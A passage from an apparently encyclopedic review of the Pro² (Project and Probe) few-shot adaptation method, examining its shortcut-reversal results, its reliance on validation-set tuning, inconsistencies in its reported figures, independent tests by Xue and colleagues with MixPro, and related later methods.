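The source classifier's scores help to explain the minority results. That classifier and the first Pro² direction are both trained to predict the source labels as well as possible, so they should be similar. With $d=1$, using that direction's predictions unchanged gives roughly 75% accuracy on the Waterbirds minority target, and reversing them gives roughly 77% on the CelebA one. Both are about 20 percentage points below Pro²'s accuracy with more directions and 128 images per label.

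A user still needs a way to choose $d$ for a new target. Chen and colleagues listed better ways of finding the optimal number of features as future work in the first version's conclusion, but dropped this from the published one. The paper's only rule is to use more directions for larger shifts.

### Reversing the shortcut

A classifier could do well on the minority target from the background alone, because the head can reverse a direction and four labelled images may be enough to show that the sign has flipped. Good performance there therefore wouldn't establish that Pro² uses features of the bird, even though this target looks like the hardest test of that.

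Chen and colleagues do not consider this possibility, and write that the minority groups require a feature that focuses on the bird. The balanced target is a much better test because its backgrounds carry no information about the label.

Their own CelebA results suggest that reversal is common. The source classifier is right on 22.6% of the minority target, so someone who simply swapped its two answers would get 77.4%. With 128 images per label, Pro² scores 98.8% on the spurious target and 96.4% on the minority one. The balanced target draws half its images from each of those two populations, and a classifier that could really recognise hair colour that well would score about 97% on it. Pro² scores 81.8%. The likely explanation is that it uses gender to guess hair colour on the spurious target and uses gender the other way round on the minority target. DFR shows the same pattern, with 97.9%,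 95.9% and 78.4%. (An uneven mix of labels in the test sets could account for part of the difference.)

The results on Waterbirds are much better. The corresponding scores for Pro² are 98.2%, 96.9% and 94.4%, so the background seems to add only about three points. The source classifier correctly classifies 75.1% of the minority target, where following the background would always give the wrong answer, so it must already rely heavily on the birds.

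The collages are also good evidence that Pro² keeps features other than the easiest one. In each target, the other three pictures are uninformative rather than reversed, so a classifier must recognise clothes to reach 85% on the clothing target.

Reversal also affects the appendix test that supports the finding that a few Pro² directions capture both bird and background. Chen and colleagues fitted a "shortcut feature" on the spurious groups of Waterbirds and a "robust feature" on the minority groups, then measured how much of each feature lay outside the span of the first few directions. Capturing the two features took many more random directions than Pro² directions.

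A feature fitted on minority data may be largely a reversed background detector. In the worked example with two features, the best classifier for the minority target is (1, −4), which puts four times as much weight on the reversed background as on the bird. The part of this classifier outside the first direction has a length of 0.47, compared with 0.97 for a pure bird detector. The test would therefore greatly overstate how well the first direction captures the bird.

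According to an appendix in the paper's first version, the robust feature was trained with Group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst. The appendix lists the feature's accuracy in all four groups of bird and background. A classifier that reversed the background would fail on two of those groups, so the objection is much weaker against a feature trained this way. But according to both the main text of the same version and the published appendix, the feature was fitted on the minority groups. The published appendix also lacks the plot of the results and has two question marks where the figure number should be.

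### Tuning with labels that a user would not have

Chen and colleagues chose the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the number of directions by measuring accuracy on a separate set of labelled target images. They also used held-out target images to decide when to stop training. They describe using a target validation set as typical practice, and say that tuning without further information about the target remains an open problem. Xue and colleagues call such a large validation set "hypothetical", because a user with only a few labelled images could not have one.

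All the methods benefited from the validation set, but Pro² could benefit more. The search covered three learning rates and three penalties, which gives nine combinations for DFR and 54 for Pro², which also has six values of $d$. The best $d$ depends on how the shortcut behaves in the target, so choosing it with validation labels gives Pro² information that the four training images may not contain.

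The flat results on balanced Waterbirds may partly reflect this. Pro² scores 94.1% with four images, and another 252 add only 0.3 points.

The paper doesn't give the size of the validation set. If it held 128 images per label, a user could train DFR on them instead and score 94.0% on balanced Waterbirds and 78.4% on balanced CelebA, compared with 94.1% and 77.4% for Pro² with two images per label. Pro² would then no longer need fewer labelled images than DFR on either target. The experiments don't show how much of Pro²'s lead would remain if a user had to tune with only the few target images.

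### Figures that do not match

Chen and colleagues also compared Pro² with D-BAT and DivDis, two methods that train several classifiers to disagree on unlabelled images and so need extra data. On balanced Waterbirds with two labelled images per class, D-BAT scored 90.1%, DivDis 89.5% and Pro² 91.8%. With 32 per class, DivDis scored 93.0% and Pro² 92.7%. On balanced CelebA, the three methods scored within one percentage point of each other with two or eight images per class, and Pro² led by 2.3 points with 32.

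But in the main results, Pro² scores 94.1% on balanced Waterbirds with two images per label, compared with 91.8% in the D-BAT comparison. The paper gives no reason for the difference. With the higher figure, the lead over D-BAT would be 4.0 points instead of 1.7. On balanced CelebA, Pro² scores 83.7% in the comparison with the source classifier, higher than any of the main results for that target. The discrepancies are too small to cast doubt on the large gains over DFR, but they are as large as many of the smaller gains.

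Chen and colleagues also describe the backbone inconsistently, calling it "CLIP-ViT-L/16" in one part of the appendix and "ViT-L-16 SWAG E2E v1" in another. CLIP networks learn from images paired with captions, while SWAG networks learn from images paired with hashtags. The second name is probably right, since it matches a network in the public TorchVision library, where Xue and colleagues also got their SWAG backbone.

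If so, the backbone would have learned to recognise the target's animals before the experiment began, which may be why five images per category are enough for 99% on Living17. In TorchVision, "E2E" marks SWAG networks that were trained further on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and the makers of Living17 built it from ImageNet categories.

The code might settle these questions, but Chen's web page has only a PDF for this paper, though it links to code for several of her others.

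## Independent tests and reception

The only independent test of Pro² appears to be by Xue and colleagues, who compared it with their own few-shot method, MixPro, in a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. MixPro beat Pro², as one would expect in the paper introducing MixPro. More surprisingly, Teney and colleagues' method also generally beat Pro², although the Pro² paper had found the opposite.

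### How MixPro works

MixPro trains its classifier on source and target data together. It pairs every source image with a randomly chosen target image of the same class and takes a weighted average of their embeddings:

$$(1-s)\,f(x^{\text{source}})+s\,f(x^{\text{target}}).$$

The mixing weight $s$ is the same for every pair. An ordinary linear probe then learns from the mixtures.

With four target images on Waterbirds, this gives 4,795 mixtures, one for each source image. The source data contain 1,113 waterbirds, so each of the two target waterbirds appears in roughly 560 mixtures, with a different source bird each time. If both target waterbirds face left, every waterbird mixture is shifted slightly towards "left". But the source birds face both ways, so beak direction becomes a less reliable guide, and the probe should rely on it less, though probably not ignore it.

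Mixing can also weaken a shortcut. In the earlier two-feature example, source waterbirds average +1 on both the bird and background features, while waterbirds in the minority target average +1 on the bird feature and −1 on the background feature. Waterbirds in the mixtures therefore average +1 on the bird feature and $1-2s$ on the background feature. At $s=0.5$ the background averages cancel, so only the bird feature predicts the label. At $s=0.9$ the background average is −0.8, and the probe can use the reversed shortcut.

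Setting $s=1$ removes the source data and gives DFR. In a theoretical model with one shortcut, Xue and colleagues found that the best $s$ rises as the shift becomes more severe and falls when the target data are noisier or scarcer. On three real datasets, the best $s$ was also lower for smaller target sets.

### The comparison

Xue and colleagues used eight datasets. Three have similar shortcuts: Waterbirds, UrbanCars (city or country cars, with both the background and a nearby object as shortcuts) and bFFHQ (young or old faces, with gender as the shortcut). For each of these three, they tested a balanced target and a minority target.

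The targets in the other five datasets come from a domain that is absent from the source data. In Camelyon17 they again come from a new hospital, and in Terra Incognita they are wildlife photographs from a new camera location. In PACS, the source images are photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the targets are sketches. In VLCS and Office-Home, the targets come from a new collection or style of image.

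The target sets had 2, 4, 8 or 16 images per class, except for Terra Incognita, where the maximum was 8 because the smallest class has only 12 images. Xue and colleagues ran each experiment five times. They tested all eight datasets with the SWAG vision transformer, leaving its weights unchanged, and six of them with ResNet50, an older and smaller network that they first fine-tuned on the source data. The baselines were Pro², Teney's method, DFR and a version of DFR that trains on blends of target embeddings.

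The testers seem to have treated Pro² fairly. They tried the same 54 combinations of settings for it as the original paper did, and 45 for MixPro. They also used the same optimiser, batch size and number of training passes as Chen and colleagues.

MixPro beat the baselines as a group by an average of 4.3% with two target images per class and 3.9% with four, and by at most 7%. The paper shows most individual methods' accuracies only in plots, so it doesn't give an exact margin over Pro².

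Pro²'s performance depended on the type of shift. On the three datasets with shortcuts, it did better on balanced targets than on minority ones, where it was worse than the other methods. It also did relatively badly on entirely new domains. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the projection, which may discard features that matter only in the target, as in their theorem about Pro².

This explanation is plausible but can't be complete. The main comparison used a large validation set to choose $d$, so Pro² should have been able to roughly match DFR by keeping all 1,024 directions. It may have fallen short because the later directions became very short in training, which is possible under the formula that Xue and colleagues analyse, and the head therefore made little use of them.

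The finding about minority targets also combines three datasets, so it doesn't directly contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that Project and Probe beat DFR on the Waterbirds minority target with two images per label. It is also consistent with the disappearance of that lead with more images.

Xue and colleagues left out spurious targets, where Pro² does well, so their results may understate how well it performs in general. However, a user gains little from adapting to those targets.

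### A penalty or a strict constraint

The two papers differ on whether Pro² or Teney's method is better. Both teams had an interest in their own method winning, but Xue and colleagues are the more disinterested source on this question because they had no obvious stake in which of their baselines did better.

Teney's original paper doesn't specify how to use the method with target data, so they had to choose a way. They trained 96 linear models on the source data, with a penalty for similarity, and fitted a linear classifier on the 96 outputs using the target images. This is very close to Pro² with 96 directions and a penalty in place of the strict constraint. It may be stronger than the version Teney and colleagues described, which picks a single model.

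Xue and colleagues suggest that the penalty works better because it is more flexible, since its strength can be tuned. They tried five values. Chen and colleagues had used the same difference to explain why the constraint worked better. The two explanations can't both be right in general, though each could hold on some datasets. Only Waterbirds and Camelyon17 appear in both papers.

Xue and colleagues write the penalty as a sum of dot products, which keeps falling when two directions turn past a right angle and start to oppose each other, so the penalty is also not just a looser form of the constraint. A fairer test would keep the number of directions and the way of fitting the target data the same, and change only the rule that keeps the directions apart.

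### Tuning without a validation set

Like the original experiments, the main comparison relied on a validation set that a real user wouldn't have. Xue and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on five datasets (Terra Incognita, VLCS, UrbanCars, bFFHQ and Office-Home) using only the few target images. They chose the settings that did best in two-fold cross-validation, training on each half of these images in turn and testing on the other.

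MixPro was still the best method. Accuracy fell for the methods overall, mostly by less than 10%. Xue and colleagues call this reasonable, but it is large compared with the differences between methods. In the original experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, Pro² led DFR by an average of 9 points with two images per label. Pro² might keep much of that lead without a validation set, because DFR would also lose some accuracy, but the five datasets include neither Waterbirds nor CelebA.

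Cross-validation is a very crude way to choose settings with so few images. On a two-class dataset with two images per class, each half has one image of each class, so the whole procedure makes only four test predictions, and the accuracy must be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Many of Pro²'s 54 combinations of settings will therefore tie, and a user would have to choose $d$ almost arbitrarily.

### Adapting without the source data

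Once Pro² has learned its directions, a user can adapt it to any number of new targets without the source data, whereas standard MixPro needs the source embeddings every time. This practical advantage could matter to a hospital that is allowed to share a trained model but not anything derived from individual patients' scans.

Xue and colleagues also tested a variant, MixPro-CM, that removes most of this advantage. It keeps only the average source embedding of each class and mixes every target embedding with the average for its class. A two-class problem with embeddings of 1,024 numbers requires storing 2,048 numbers. Pro² stores the same amount at $d=2$ and eight times as much at $d=16$. MixPro-CM was slightly less accurate than standard MixPro but beat every other method in the main comparison, including Pro².

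Both versions of MixPro keep the backbone fixed, as Pro² does. Xue and colleagues compared MixPro with a method that adjusts some of the backbone's internal layers. On the PACS sketches, with a small ResNet18 backbone, MixPro scored 75.4% with one image per class and the other method scored 72.5%. With ten images per class, the scores were 79.5% and 79.4%. These results give some support to keeping the backbone fixed when there are very few labels, but they aren't evidence for Pro²'s projection.

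### Conferences and later work

Pro² was first presented publicly at workshops of the 2023 ICLR conference, under the title *Project with Source, Probe with Target*. One workshop, on trustworthy machine learning with limited data and computation, selected the paper for a talk. It also appeared at a workshop on foundation models.

The workshop abstract described the learned projection as "optimal for classification in an information-theoretic sense". Chen and colleagues dropped this claim from the abstract of the 2024 conference paper and kept only the argument about bias and variance. The change was sensible because the theorem behind the dropped claim is weak.

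Xue and colleagues describe Pro² as the study most relevant to their own, and they reused its balanced and minority targets. Few later papers, if any, appear to have tested or extended Pro². Project-Probe-Aggregate has a similar name but is a separate method that aims to improve worst-group accuracy, not to adapt a classifier to a particular target.

Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn, who co-wrote the Pro² paper, later worked on a broadly similar method. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) train up to 100 classifiers on top of one network, then use a few labelled target examples to set each classifier's weight. The paper doesn't cite Pro², so it is neither a test nor an acknowledged extension of it.

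The new method, HyRe, makes its classifiers differ by adding a different fixed random function to each one. Lee and colleagues write that in early experiments, explicitly penalizing similarity often produced classifiers that were diverse but inaccurate. HyRe's weights can't be negative, so if every classifier relies on the same shortcut, HyRe can't reverse it, whereas Pro² can on a minority target.

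HyRe reached 75.2% accuracy on Camelyon17, compared with 71.5% for a plain average of the classifiers, though the results varied by several points between runs. It gave essentially no improvement on four other datasets with natural shifts, including FMoW. Lee and colleagues suggest that the right classifier for those targets may lie outside the range their ensemble covers. Pro² has the same limitation. HyRe did best at a different task, adapting models that score chatbot answers so that they reflect particular users' preferences.

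Other recent work may have made the ordinary probe a stronger alternative to Project and Probe. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that a penalty on large weights biases the probe towards features with high variance. Such features need less weight to have the same effect, so the probe will tend to rely on the shortcut if it is one of them. Whitening the embeddings removes this bias by giving every direction the same variance.

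Holstege and colleagues found that whitening made linear probes more robust to shortcuts and could also improve deep feature reweighting (DFR). With only four target images, a user would have to estimate the variances for whitening from other data, such as the source set. Pro² probably couldn't benefit from whitening in the same way, because it relies on uneven variances to separate features.

### Few-shot adaptation with image-text models

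Many newer few-shot methods start from CLIP, which can classify images without any labelled examples by comparing each image's embedding with the embeddings of the class names. These methods then use the few labelled images to improve CLIP's classifier.

ProLIP, the method in *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024), adjusts the matrix that maps CLIP's image features into the space it shares with text. One version needs no labels from the new conditions. It adjusts the matrix once for each test image to make CLIP's average prediction for that image more confident. On ImageNet and several shifted versions of it, this version worked better than an earlier method that adjusted the text prompt.

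*ORION* (2026) also uses perpendicular directions, but for text. It replaces CLIP's embeddings of the class names with perpendicular ones, which existing few-shot methods then use as their starting point. The gains across 11 datasets were largest with one to four images per class. On a dataset of textures, one existing method improved by 7.6% with a single image per class.

These results aren't comparable with Pro²'s, because ProLIP and ORION use what CLIP has learned about the names of the classes, while Pro² needs a large set of older images with the same labels as the target. A hospital with thousands of labelled scans from its old imaging software would still have the kind of data Chen and colleagues designed Pro² for.
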